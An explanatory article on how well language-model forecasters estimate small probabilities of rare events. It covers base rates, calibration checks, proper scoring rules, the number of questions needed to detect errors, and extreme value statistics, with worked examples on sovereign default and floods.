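# How well language models estimate the probabilities of rare, high-impact events

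## Rare events, calibration and who makes the forecasts

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news reports, past cases and arguments, rather than by running a mathematical model on a table of data. People have done it in organized tournaments for more than a decade, and researchers now test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on the same task. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose scores on ForecastBench, a widely used test, were statistically indistinguishable from those of elite human forecasters. But average scores like these are weak evidence of how well a system forecasts events with a chance of a few percent or less, which include many that people most want forecasts of, such as wars, pandemics and financial crises.

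A forecaster might be asked whether a particular government will default on its bonds within a year. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) covers 327 debt restructurings since 1815 and puts creditors' average loss at about 45%. At that rate, a lender with $100 million of the bonds would lose around $45 million in a default. The lender's expected loss is $45,000 if the probability of default within the year is 0.1%, $450,000 if it is 1% and $2.25 million if it is 5%.

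Now suppose that these bonds pay $1 million a year more than safe ones, and that $200,000 buys insurance against half of any loss. (Both prices are invented for the example.) The lender's average gain over holding safe bonds is then:

| Probability of default | Hold, uninsured | Hold, insured | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $955,000 | $777,500 | Hold, uninsured |
| 1% | $550,000 | $575,000 | Hold, insured |
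| 5% | −$1,250,000 | −$325,000 | Sell |

The insurance is worth buying once the probability of default passes about 0.9%, and the bonds stop being worth holding at about 3.6%. Both of the lender's decisions therefore depend on differences below 4%, so a forecast of "under 5%" doesn't help. The calculation is simplified. Actual losses in past defaults ranged from zero to 100%, and a lender that a default would ruin should pay more for insurance than the expected loss.

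### Base rates and the wording of the question

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened in a relevant class of past cases. Records of sovereign default are unusually good. According to S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Sovereign Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025), 1.30% of the governments the agency rated defaulted on foreign-currency debt in an average year between 1975 and 2024. But the rate varies greatly with the class chosen. It was 0.17% for governments that began the year rated BBB, 0.34% for BB, 2.62% for B, and 31.25% for the lowest grades, CCC and CC.

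The low default rates are based on very few cases. The published percentages for BBB-rated governments are consistent with a single default in 592 country-years, so one more default would have doubled the rate. Governments rated A have a one-year default rate of zero but a three-year rate of 0.21%, so a recorded rate of zero does not mean that default is impossible.

In forecasting, an event is an outcome that a written rule can settle by a set date, and the wording of the rule can change the answer. In March 2024 Argentina offered to swap peso bonds for new ones with later maturities. S&P Global Ratings judged the exchange distressed and recorded a default in local currency, but left the country's foreign-currency rating unchanged. The answer to "Will Argentina default in 2024?" therefore depends on which currency the question specifies. The probability also depends on whether the question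 covers one government or all rated governments. Default is rare for any one government, but at least one rated government defaulted in each of the 13 years to 2024.

Wording matters even more for pandemic declarations. The World Health Organization (WHO) has declared nine public health emergencies of international concern. They fell in eight of the twenty calendar years from 2007 to 2026, so a forecaster might start from a 40% chance for a given year, which is not rare. A "pandemic emergency" is a higher level of alert, introduced by amendments that took effect only on 19 September 2025 (Burci, *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*, 2026). When the WHO Director-General declared the ninth emergency, he found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for the higher level (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). Forecasters therefore have almost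 no record of pandemic emergencies to count, and must judge which earlier outbreaks would have qualified. If only Covid-19 would have, the base rate is one in twenty years, or 5% a year. Adding the 2009 influenza pandemic makes it 10%.

These are all binary questions, which resolve yes or no. For a distributional question, the forecaster gives probabilities for the whole range of a quantity, often as quantiles. The 95% quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below with 95% probability. The tail is the unlikely end of the range, and a tail probability is the chance that the outcome lands there. A quantile also implies an answer to a binary question. If a forecaster puts the 95% quantile for next week's change in Apple's share price at 8%, they imply a 5% chance that the price will rise by more than 8%. But a binary question covers only one threshold, not how far past it the outcome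 may go, and most of the damage from a flood or an epidemic may depend on that. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge as a limitation in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench had only binary questions as of late 2025.

### Calibration, discrimination and the lowest bin

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 2% of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 2% chance will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have either one without the other. For example, someone who gave every rated government a 1.30% chance of default in every year since 1975 would have been perfectly calibrated overall, but would have given Switzerland the same chance of default as Ukraine.

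Credit ratings, by contrast, rank governments well by risk of default, but they are letters, not probabilities. S&P Global Ratings measures the ranking with a Gini ratio, on which 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no ordering, and its foreign-currency ratings average about 0.90 over one year. Suppose an analyst converted the ratings into probabilities and made them all ten times too low. The order and the Gini ratio would stay the same, but the lender would see 0.5% where the true probability was 5%, and would hold uninsured bonds that it ought to sell.

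A calibration check would in principle catch that error, but the usual summary, expected calibration error, is too coarse. To calculate it, researchers sort forecasts into bins by stated probability, compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scored models on 1,367 resolved events, reports that strong models typically have an expected calibration error of 0.05 or less, while weaker ones fall between 0.06 and 0.2.

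A model can have an overall calibration error below 0.05 and still underestimate rare events by a factor of ten. Suppose it makes 1,000 forecasts, 200 of them at 0.5%. About one of those 200 events should happen, but ten do, so the true rate is 5%. If the other 800 forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the overall error is 0.2 × 0.045, or 0.009, which looks very good. Even if all 1,000 forecasts were at 0.5% and too low by the same factor, the error would be 0.045, still within the range of the strong models.

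Errors can also cancel inside a bin. With ten equal bins, the lowest covers 0 to 10%, so it groups forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 5% together. If that bin holds 100 forecasts of 1% and 100 forecasts of 9%, the expected number of events is ten. If five events then occur in each group, the total matches and the bin shows no gap, even though the 1% forecasts were too low by a factor of five. Evaluators therefore need to examine small probabilities separately, on a finer scale, and with a great many forecasts.

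### What a language-model forecaster consists of

In the simplest setup, a researcher gives a model a question and asks for a probability. Alur and colleagues' system instead runs several copies of the model as agents, which work independently and can search a collection of news. Each agent chooses a query, reads the results, uses them to choose the next query, and eventually states a probability with its reasoning. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested a version with ten agents.

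Many runs are used because single runs are unstable. Alur and colleagues write that an agent may miss a key piece of information, settle on the wrong base rate, or produce an outlying estimate by chance. Settling on the wrong base rate is presumably the most damaging of these errors when the event is rare, because the estimate may then depend mostly on the base rate.

The system then combines ten probabilities into one. A plain average was hard to beat. When the researchers had a model read all the forecasts and issue its own final estimate, it was much less accurate than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor agent that looks for disagreements among the runs and searches further to settle them, often to look up a base rate or check a factual claim. The last step is Platt scaling, a formula that here pushes probabilities away from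 50%. A stated "2%" therefore reflects the model, the search results, the rule for combining runs and the final adjustment.

Other designs are simpler. Of the eight systems in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, several retrieve articles and forecast once, one takes the median of eight forecasts, and another takes the mean of eight, with no supervisor or later adjustment. When the probability is small, the choice between mean and median can change the decision. If seven runs return 0.5% and the eighth returns 10%, the median is 0.5% and the mean is about 1.7%. The lender would buy insurance if it used the mean, but not if it used the median. Neither rule is always right, because the eighth run may have found a real warning that the others missed, or may have misread an article.

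Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that all the runs share. Using several different models should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of how to combine model forecasts, cites evidence that frontier models' forecasts can be highly correlated.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the separate question of how often a language model itself produces a rare harmful output.

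### The usual comparisons

Researchers mostly judge model forecasts against those of skilled people. For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a group of superforecasters, people picked for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer 200 of the benchmark's questions, and used their median forecast as the standard for the models. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly runs contests between AI systems and its Pro Forecasters, whom it pays and selects for their track records. The number of shared questions can be small. Alur and colleagues count only 48 in the Metaculus series that allow a comparison between models and humans. If each of those questions were about an event with a 2% probability, we would expect about one of the events to happen.

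Prediction markets provide another standard. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 3 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 3%. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues found that their system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the price alone. Very low prices may overstate the probability of an event, however. A trader who thinks a 3-cent contract is worth 1 cent must tie up 97 cents until the question closes to bet against it, for an expected gain of 2 cents. If the contract has years to run and the market pays no interest on deposits, a savings account may well be the better investment, so traders may leave the price uncorrected.

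Market prices also affect scores on ForecastBench. About half of its questions come from markets and forecasting websites. While such a question is open, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast of the previous day. They reason that crowd forecasts move toward the truth as the deadline approaches. This is sensible for a question that closes next month, but forecasts of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 are scored against the crowd for years. During that time, a model that rightly gave a much lower probability than the crowd would score worse than one that agreed with it.

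Models can also copy the crowd's forecasts. Bastani and colleagues found that when the prompt included market forecasts, the answers of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with them and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A good score under those conditions mainly reflects the market's accuracy.

### Events with and without precedents

Some rare events have many precedents. One ForecastBench question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-meter individual medley a month later. Any one record seldom falls in a given month, but there are many records and decades of data on when people broke them. Sovereign defaults are also rare, but Graf von Luckner and colleagues count 205 default spells since 1815. Forecasters can work out a base rate for events like these, and researchers can pose hundreds of similar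 questions and count how many of the events that a model puts at 1% happen.

Human extinction has no precedent, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. Other rare events have limited precedents. Karger and colleagues give the offensive use of a nuclear weapon in the next ten years as an example of an important question with no time series for a standard statistical model to use. The only such uses came within days of each other in August 1945, when only one country had nuclear weapons. No past event has been classed as a pandemic emergency, but there have been similar events, and forecasters can disagree about which ones to count.

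When an event has no precedents, forecasters have to estimate its probability by argument. They often break the event into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply. Errors multiply too, so if each of four estimates is 50% too high, the product is about five times the correct value. A single forecast of an event that has never happened is also nearly impossible to check against outcomes. The best substitute may be to test the same forecaster on rare events that do have precedents and hope that the skill carries over. It may not, because much of the skill in forecasting defaults or sports records lies in finding the right class of past cases. Alur and colleagues point out that even among superforecasters, ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another.

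## How small probabilities are scored and how much data a verdict needs

Evaluators test a forecaster on rare events that have precedents by collecting questions whose outcomes are known and applying a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule determines how much an error in a small probability affects the score. Whether evaluators can detect the error depends mostly on how many questions they have, and small probabilities require many.

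### Four scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

and lower is better. (Some authors add the squares for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Reversing its sign makes it a penalty, measured in units called nats:

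−ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

A forecast of 1% therefore costs 4.6 nats if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.0001.

The usual score for a quantile is the pinball loss. If a forecaster states the value r for the quantile at level a, and the outcome is y, the loss is

a × (y − r) if y is above r, (1 − a) × (r − y) if y is below r.

The forecaster who put the 95% quantile for Apple's weekly price change at 8% has a loss of 0.95 × 4, or 3.8, if the price rises by 12%, but only 0.05 × 4, or 0.2, if it rises by 4%. Raising r slightly reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit if the outcome is above r and increases it by 0.05 per unit if the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when 5% of outcomes lie above r, so the true 95% quantile is the best answer.

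For a whole distribution, let F(z) be the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score added up over every threshold, and it also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. Its unit is that of the quantity itself, so wide ranges of large values can dominate it. Brier scores and the CRPS can therefore rank the same forecasters in opposite order, and have done so for language models.

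All four rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals q. The absolute difference between p and o, however, is improper. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), so a forecaster who believes that an event has a 2% chance gets the best expected score by stating 0%.

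Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, used 16,015 records of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest to show how badly an improper scoring rule can mislead. Five runs of a weather model gave forecasts whose spread was too narrow, and Gneiting and Raftery calculated what multiple of that spread gave the best score under each rule. The best multiple was 1.62 for the CRPS and 2.41 for the log score, which is presumably higher because the log score heavily penalizes outcomes far out in the tail. For an improper rule that rewards the probability density at the outcome, it was 0.05, which would have shrunk the already narrow spread to a twentieth of its size.

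The term q(1 − q) also explains why raw Brier scores on rare events look good. On events with a 1% chance, an ideal forecaster averages 0.0099 and one who always says 0% averages 0.01. Scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

### What an error in the tail costs

Subtracting the score of an ideal forecaster leaves the extra penalty for being wrong. Under the Brier score it is (p − q)². Under the log score it is

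q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Four errors compare as follows:

| True probability | Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Forecasting 60% for an event whose true probability is 50% adds about 123 times as much expected penalty as forecasting 1% for a 0.1% event under the Brier score, but only 3 times as much under the log score. For the bond lender in the earlier example, the first error would cost nothing, since selling is right at both 50% and 60%. But if the lender forecasts a 1% chance of default when the true chance is 0.1%, it buys insurance it doesn't need and gives up $177,500 on average.

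Gneiting and Raftery trace the difference between the scores to the decisions that each one represents. Many decisions have a threshold c, a probability above which it pays to act. The extra penalty of a smooth proper rule is a weighted sum over the thresholds between the truth and the forecast:

∫ (c − q) w(c) dc, from q to p.

The Brier score gives every threshold c the same weight, w(c) = 2. The log score uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The lender's threshold for buying insurance was about 0.9%. Someone with thresholds that low should prefer the log score, or at least not rely on the Brier score alone.

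The log score only partly guards against complacency. When the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast ten times too high is penalized nearly five times as heavily on average as one ten times too low. If missing a disaster is worse than a false alarm, the user may want a different weight. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes w(c) = (c + ε)^(−α). Setting α above 1.5 penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor, and the small constant ε keeps the penalty finite even for a forecast of zero. The paper compares estimates with known probabilities, but the same weights also define a proper score for yes-or-no outcomes. Somebody has to choose α and ε, and the choice can change which forecaster scores best.

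### The case against the log score

Metaculus prefers log scores because one of its main goals is to forecast consequential tail events. In its *Scores FAQ*, however, it warns users that moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if not. The same holds for moving from 1% to 0.1%, and a forecast of zero gets a score of negative infinity if the event happens.

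Under the log score, a single missed event can decide a ranking. Suppose Ana and Ben answer 200 questions about events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Ana always says 50% and Ben always says 60%, so Ana's expected lead is about 4.1 nats. On one more question, Ana says 0.01%, Ben says 2%, and the event happens. Ben gains 5.3 nats on Ana, which would put him ahead. Under the Brier score, Ana's expected lead is 2.0, and the last question reduces it by only 0.04.

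Whether Ben deserves to win depends on what the ranking is for. The difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the factor by which the outcomes should multiply our odds on one set of forecasts over the other. When an event happens that Ben thought 200 times as likely as Ana did, it is strong evidence for his estimate, and the Brier score almost ignores it. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* also found that the quadratic (Brier) score ranks forecasters poorly compared with the log score. But Ana is still the better choice for someone who wants forecasts of everyday questions. A ranking that reverses when the question with the largest penalty is left out is also weak support for any general claim about skill.

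Platforms can limit extreme scores by clipping, which means replacing extreme forecasts with less extreme ones before scoring. If a platform clips yes-or-no forecasts at 1%, then forecasts of 1%, 0.1% and 0.001% all get the same score. For forecasts of numbers, Metaculus adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every distribution. If one forecaster puts a density of 0.001 on the value that occurs and another puts 0.0001, the tenfold difference would normally be worth 2.3 nats. After the addition, the densities are 0.011 and 0.0101, and the difference is worth 0.09 nats. This prevents extreme scores but removes most of the information about the far tail. An evaluator interested in rare events would do better to record the unclipped forecasts and report how the ranking changes with the clipping level or added density.

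### How many questions it takes

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1% to each of 300 independent events, and none happens. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no events would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence the evaluator can rule out only rates above about 1%. In general, n questions with no events rule out rates above roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions with no events. That result would be unlikely even if the true rate were 0.1%, because 3,000 questions would then produce about three events on average.

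Three hundred questions are enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from a rate of 1% reasonably well. Suppose the evaluator rejects an estimate of 0.1% as too low if two or more of the 300 events happen. The evaluator would wrongly reject the estimate about 4% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%, and correctly reject it about 80% of the time if the true rate were 1%.

Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% to a similar standard takes about 9,000 questions. The expected numbers of events are then 9 and 18. An evaluator who rejects 0.1% when at least 15 events occur will do so about 4% of the time if the true probability is 0.1%, and about 79% of the time if it is 0.2%. The log score shows why so many questions are needed. Each event favors the forecaster who said 0.2% by 0.69 nats, while each question without an event favors the one who said 0.1% by only 0.001, so about 690 uneventful questions offset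 one event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* covers 1,367 events, which would be far too few for this test even if all of them had been this unlikely.

Average scores on mixed questions are much less sensitive to errors in small probabilities. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a Brier score of 0.186 on 1,502 questions, with a 95% interval from 0.176 to 0.196. The margin of 0.01 is about 123 times the penalty for giving a 0.1% event a probability of 1%. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would take about 23 million questions to reduce it to the size of the penalty, even if the model made this error on every question.

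Comparing two models on the same questions, as Li and colleagues also did, removes much of this noise because questions on which the models agree cancel out. But the number of questions about rare events still limits what the comparison can show. If only 50 of 1,500 questions concern events with a chance near 0.1%, the other 1,450 are almost useless for judging how the models handle such events.

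### When many questions depend on one event

The calculations above assume independent questions. In practice, one war could settle questions about oil prices, refugee numbers, sanctions, shipping and a dozen ceasefire dates. If n questions come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the overall rate as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 300 questions in groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 31. If none of the events happens, the evaluator can then rule out only rates above roughly 10%, not 1%. If each group depended entirely on one war, there would be ten independent cases, and a clean record would be consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

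Overlapping deadlines have a similar effect. If a benchmark asks every week whether a certain rare event will happen in the next four weeks, one event resolves four questions as "yes". Questions asked one, two and three weeks apart share three, two and one of their four weeks, so their outcomes have correlations of about 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard test for comparing two forecasters that accounts for this by adding twice the covariances of nearby score differences to the variance. Here that multiplies the variance by 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 4, so a year of weekly questions provides about as much information as 13 independent ones.

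This correction works only if the correlations appear in the data. In a sample with no war, thirty questions whose answers would all have changed if war had broken out look like thirty separate successes. Evaluators therefore have to group related questions by their content before they know the outcomes. The problem is worse under the log score, because if war does break out, a model that gave it a very low probability receives the large penalty thirty times for what may be one mistake.

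### Why scoring only the disasters rewards alarmists

With so few events, it is tempting to look only at the cases where something extreme happened and ask who saw it coming. Newspapers do this after financial crises and storms. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official over their failure to warn the public. (The scientists were later acquitted.)

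If an evaluator counts only questions where the event happened, the Brier score reduces to (1 − p)², so the best strategy is to forecast disaster at 100% every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* takes its title from the choice honest forecasters then face between stating what they believe and looking good after a catastrophe. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that alarmists face no penalty in the meantime, because nobody evaluates their forecasts until a disaster occurs.

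Lerch and colleagues simulated the problem with 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution whose center varied from case to case. One forecaster knew the center. A second knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The third, an alarmist, knew the center but always added 2.5 to it, although only 5% of outcomes exceeded 1.64. Their average scores were as follows, with lower being better:

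| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the center | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Knows the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Alarmist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The alarmist scores best when only extreme outcomes are counted, despite being by far the worst forecaster overall. This advantage disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because an informed forecaster then gets the extremes right too. Wars and financial crises are presumably closer to unpredictable.

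Real data gave similar results. The same researchers compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over all quarters did worse than a simpler one when they counted only the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation. Scored on those quarters alone, all four models also appeared to forecast inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

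The last column of the table shows the remedy. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where the weight w(z) might be 1 for thresholds above 1.64 and 0 below. The weight depends on the threshold and not on what happened, so every case counts and the score remains proper. As *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) explains, a forecaster who puts probability above the threshold pays for it whenever the outcome stays below. That is what catches the alarmist. Weather researchers already use the method to evaluate AI. For example, *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) applies it to a comparison of an AI weather model with a conventional one on extreme rain.

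But weighting cannot make up for missing events. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution whose upper tail was fat, meaning it thinned slowly. They compared a forecast that had a normal, much thinner tail with one halfway between that forecast and the true distribution. The second forecast was better, but as the threshold rose, tests based on the weighted CRPS increasingly favored the thin-tailed forecast. Few or no outcomes lay above the highest thresholds, and then the forecast that assigns the least probability to that region gets the best score.

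Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. If 300 independent events each have a 0.1% chance, there is a 74% chance that none of them happens. If none does, a forecaster who said 0% every time beats one who correctly said 0.1%, under both the Brier score and the log score. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at telling a good forecast from a bad one. The ordinary log score did particularly well when one of the competing forecasts was exactly right. Threshold weighting helps focus on the decisions that matter, but it doesn't reduce the data needed.

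Even with unlimited data, scores cannot show whether a forecast is right about the most extreme part of a distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that expected scores cannot separate forecasts by features such as how fast the tail thins. Suppose a forecaster takes a thin-tailed distribution and mixes in one part in a million of a fat-tailed one. Far enough out, the fat-tailed part makes up nearly all the remaining probability, so the mixture has a fat tail. Yet the expected score barely changes, and mixing in less would change it even less. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, therefore propose a separate check of whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often, and by as much, as the forecasts imply.

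## Extreme value statistics and the limits of a single probability

The separate check that Allen and colleagues propose is modeled on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the chances of outcomes larger than any on record. For example, an engineer with 60 years of river levels may need to know the height that the river has a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a given year. The record is too short to find this height by counting, so the engineer fits a curve to the highest levels and extends it. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the curve falls toward zero, and 60 years of data usually leave that very uncertain.

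### Yearly maxima and return levels

The older approach divides a record into blocks, usually years, and keeps the highest value in each. If the underlying values are independent and come from one distribution, a theorem restricts what the maxima of long blocks can look like. After suitable shifting and rescaling, as *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) explains, any limit they approach must be one of three types, called Weibull, Gumbel and Fréchet. The generalized extreme value distribution, or GEV, covers all three with one formula:

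P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ is the location, σ is the scale, and ξ is the shape parameter, which determines how fast the tail thins. If ξ is positive, the distribution has a fat tail with no upper limit. If ξ is zero, the tail thins exponentially and the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)). If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ.

Engineers usually report the result as a return level. The T-year return level is the height that the yearly maximum has a 1/T chance of exceeding:

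μ + (σ/ξ) × ([−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1)

The term "100-year level" can mislead. A river has a 1% chance of passing its 100-year level in any given year, so the chance that it passes it at least once in 30 years is about 26%.

Suppose two rivers both have a location of 5 meters and a scale of 0.5 meters, but one has a shape of 0 and the other a shape of 0.2. Their 10-year levels are 6.1 and 6.4 meters, a difference that would be very hard to detect from a short record. Their 100-year levels are 7.3 and 8.8 meters, and their 1,000-year levels are 8.5 and 12.5 meters.

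### Excesses over a threshold

Keeping only yearly maxima discards data. A year with three great floods contributes one value, and so does a year with none. The peaks-over-threshold method instead uses every value above a high threshold u. Under much the same conditions, the excess over u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same as for the maxima, though the scale generally differs. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σ). Multiplying the right-hand side by the chance of passing u gives the overall chance of passing u + y.

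With a threshold of 0 and a scale of 1, the shape has these effects:

| Shape ξ | Chance of exceeding 3 | Chance of exceeding 10 | Level with a 0.1% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 2.8% | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.0045% | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 9.5% | 0.41% | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2.8% | 61.2 |

The chance of exceeding 10 is (1 + 0.5 × 10)^(−2), or 1 in 36, when the shape is 0.5. It is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, when the shape is 0. These differ by a factor of about 600, although the chances of exceeding 3 differ by a factor of only about 3. Part of the gap arises because the fat-tailed distribution has an average of 2, while the exponential has an average of 1. Halving the fat-tailed distribution's scale makes the averages equal, but its chance of exceeding 10 is still 0.83%, about 180 times that of the exponential.

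Suppose the values are a fund's daily losses, measured in percentage points beyond a threshold that losses exceed on 5% of trading days. A loss more than 10 points beyond the threshold would then occur, on average, about once every three years if the shape is 0.5, and about once every 1,800 years if it is 0.

### How much a short record reveals about the shape

For shapes (ξ) above −0.5, the standard error of the usual maximum likelihood estimate is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. With 50 excesses and a true shape of 0.2, the standard error is 0.17, so about 95% of estimates would fall between −0.13 and 0.53. If we hold the scale at 1, the estimated chance of exceeding 10 could be anything from zero to 3.1%. In practice the estimated scale also varies, which usually offsets part of this range. Reducing the margin of error on the shape to 0.05 would take about 2,200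 excesses.

Lowering the threshold provides more excesses, but *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that the generalized Pareto formula may not describe the tail accurately that far down. Statisticians therefore refit the curve at several thresholds and check whether its shape becomes stable. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol, fixed before the analysis, that tests both this stability and how well the curve fits. The paper studies language models' test scores, but a short record of floods or market losses could presumably produce a false fat tail just as easily.

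A forecaster who is unsure of the shape should average the probabilities given by the plausible shapes, rather than use only the best estimate. If shapes of 0 and 0.5 are equally likely, the average probability of exceeding 10 is 1.4%, about twice the 0.67% that the average shape of 0.25 would give. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to forecast extreme losses and deaths. It models deaths with a version of the generalized Pareto distribution for whole numbers.

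Outside knowledge can also narrow the range. For yearly maximum temperatures, *Estimating Causal Attribution of Anthropogenic Forcing on High-Temperature Extremes* (2026) combines the data with a prior distribution for the shape. The prior covers −0.5 to 0.5 and puts about 94% of its probability below zero, because fits to temperature records often give negative shapes.

But a negative shape parameter implies a hard upper limit, and that limit can be wrong. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) describes a GEV forecast that gave zero probability to temperatures above 312.3 kelvins, or about 39°C. The temperature reached 312.6 kelvins, so the penalty under the log score was infinite. The paper recommends a blended distribution, which has no hard upper limit and gave the observed temperature a small positive probability.

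### When the past is a poor guide

Extending a curve assumes that future extremes will arise in the same way as past ones. *Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025) argues that most systems people care about break this assumption because their rules change over time. Statisticians can partly correct for a known trend, such as global warming, by letting the location of the distribution move with it. It is harder to know how to correct for a change in military technology or banking regulation.

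Sornette also argues that the largest market crashes are "dragon-kings", extremes generated by self-reinforcing mechanisms that do not drive ordinary losses. If so, a curve fitted to ordinary losses would underestimate these crashes. He reports that his group issued warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before large falls in Chinese shares. These successes are weak evidence without a count of the false alarms, for the same reason that scoring only the disasters is misleading.

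Extreme value methods also need a record of a measurable quantity. Death tolls from past epidemics can help estimate the chance of a deadlier one. For an event such as human extinction from a new technology, there may be no smaller cases to extrapolate from, so the shape parameter would be a guess.

### Tail calibration

Where enough outcomes do accumulate, evaluators can check forecasts of extremes directly. Ordinary calibration of a distributional forecast concerns where each outcome falls within its forecast. If F is the forecast cumulative distribution and y is the outcome, the values F(y) should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that 10% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, and so on. Tail calibration, as Allen and colleagues define it, concerns outcomes beyond a high threshold t, and has two parts:

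- Occurrence: the number of outcomes above t, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of passing t, should be close to 1. A higher ratio means that the forecasts were too low.
- Severity: among outcomes above t, the values (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)) should spread evenly between 0 and 1. These values show where each outcome fell within the part of its forecast that lay above t.

A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold more and more closely as t rises toward the highest possible outcome.

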